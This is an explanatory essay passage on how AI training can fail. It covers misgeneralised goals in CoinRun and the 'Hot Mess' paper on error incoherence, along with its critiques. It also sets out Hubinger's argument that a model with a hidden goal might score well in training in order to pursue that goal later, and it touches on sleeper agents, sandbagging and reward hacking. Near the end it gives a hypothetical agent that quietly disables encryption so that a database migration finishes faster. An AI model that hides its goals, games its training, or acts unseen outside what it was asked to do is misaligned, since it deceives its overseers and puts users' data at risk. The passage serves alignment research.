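During training, the coin was at the end of the level, so an agent that sought the coin and an agent that sought the end would have earned the same reward, and the score did not favour the intended goal. Testing on new levels would not have exposed the fault if the coin was still at the end. The failure left performance intact only until the coin was moved, when the agents collected fewer coins and the fault showed in the score.

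Breaking the coincidence during training would lower the reward of an agent that headed for the end of the level instead of seeking the coin. If the coin were elsewhere in 2% of levels and this agent always missed it there, its average reward would be 2% lower than that of an agent that sought the coin. However, developers need to know which coincidences to break. The researchers knew where the coin had been because they had arranged it, but the developer of a language model has no list of everything that happens to go together in its training data.

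A CoinRun agent doesn't need to know anything about its training to fail in this way. In 2019, Hubinger and different co-authors considered a failure that does require such knowledge. Suppose a model has a goal its developers don't share and works out that they will change it if it scores badly. Whatever its goal is, the model then has a reason to do well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Its scores would be no lower than an honest model's, and developers might even take them as evidence that it was safe.

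This argument explains why training might fail to remove such a model, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. An honest model can earn just as much reward, so reward alone gives no reason to expect a dishonest one. Similarly, the sleeper-agent experiments show that hidden behaviour can survive safety training once researchers have planted it, but they don't show that it arises by itself. There is also little evidence so far of models sandbagging without being asked or trained to.

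### Failures with no consistent aim

A model that heads for the wrong place or hides a goal fails consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue that capable models doing difficult work may instead fail mainly by making errors that serve no stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents.

To measure this, they gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

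$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour differs between attempts. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, which they call their most robust finding. When they compared attempts at the same question, errors were also more incoherent in the longer attempts, even though longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

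Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

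A high error-incoherence is less reassuring than it sounds. In the software tests, each attempt either passes or fails a given check. If the model passes it with probability $p$, the formula gives

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2 + p(1-p)} = p$$

A model that fails a check in one attempt out of ten scores 90% on that check, whether the failures are random slips or the same deliberate damage each time. The measure for multiple-choice questions is different, but it also describes how errors vary rather than why they happen.

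*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises the related objection that a very capable model could have tiny bias and slightly larger variance, so its few errors would be almost entirely "incoherent" even though it remained extremely effective. The post also argues that the paper assumes away models that deliberately hide their aims, and that in most of its experiments larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. A reply from the paper's side concedes that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the paper measured, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

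*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about reasoning length. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if longer reasoning did not itself make a model less coherent. The correlation would still help predict failures, but it would be weaker evidence about how the models work.

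The study also has little bearing on whether selection leaves hidden faults behind. It measures errors that lower the score on tasks with known right answers, so a sleeper agent that answers every question correctly would contribute no error. Hägele and colleagues say they don't believe that badly chosen rewards played a meaningful part in their tasks. But they worry that where a reward is badly chosen, that choice will come to dominate the error, because better models will make fewer mistakes in pursuing the reward. They therefore agree with the other view that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

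### What each view predicts

Suppose a company has an agent move a database to a new server 100 times, using copies. If incoherence is the main problem, the agent will fail in different ways. It may lose a table in one attempt and stop halfway in another, and it will do worse on longer jobs. The average score will show the problem, provided the tests are as long as the real work.

If selection is the main problem, the agent may pass every check all 100 times and still do something wrong that no check covers. For example, it may turn off encryption each time because that makes the job finish sooner. Longer tests will not reveal this unless someone adds a check for encryption. As training removes the errors that lower reward, faults like this will make up a larger share of those that remain.

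Repeating a task can help to separate random errors from consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent's random slips should therefore differ between attempts, while a consistent fault should recur. Averaging is less useful for correcting agents' errors, because agents often can't undo what they have done. Repeating a task also helps to diagnose a failure only after someone has noticed it, and the agent that turns off encryption fails no check that would prompt its operator to investigate.
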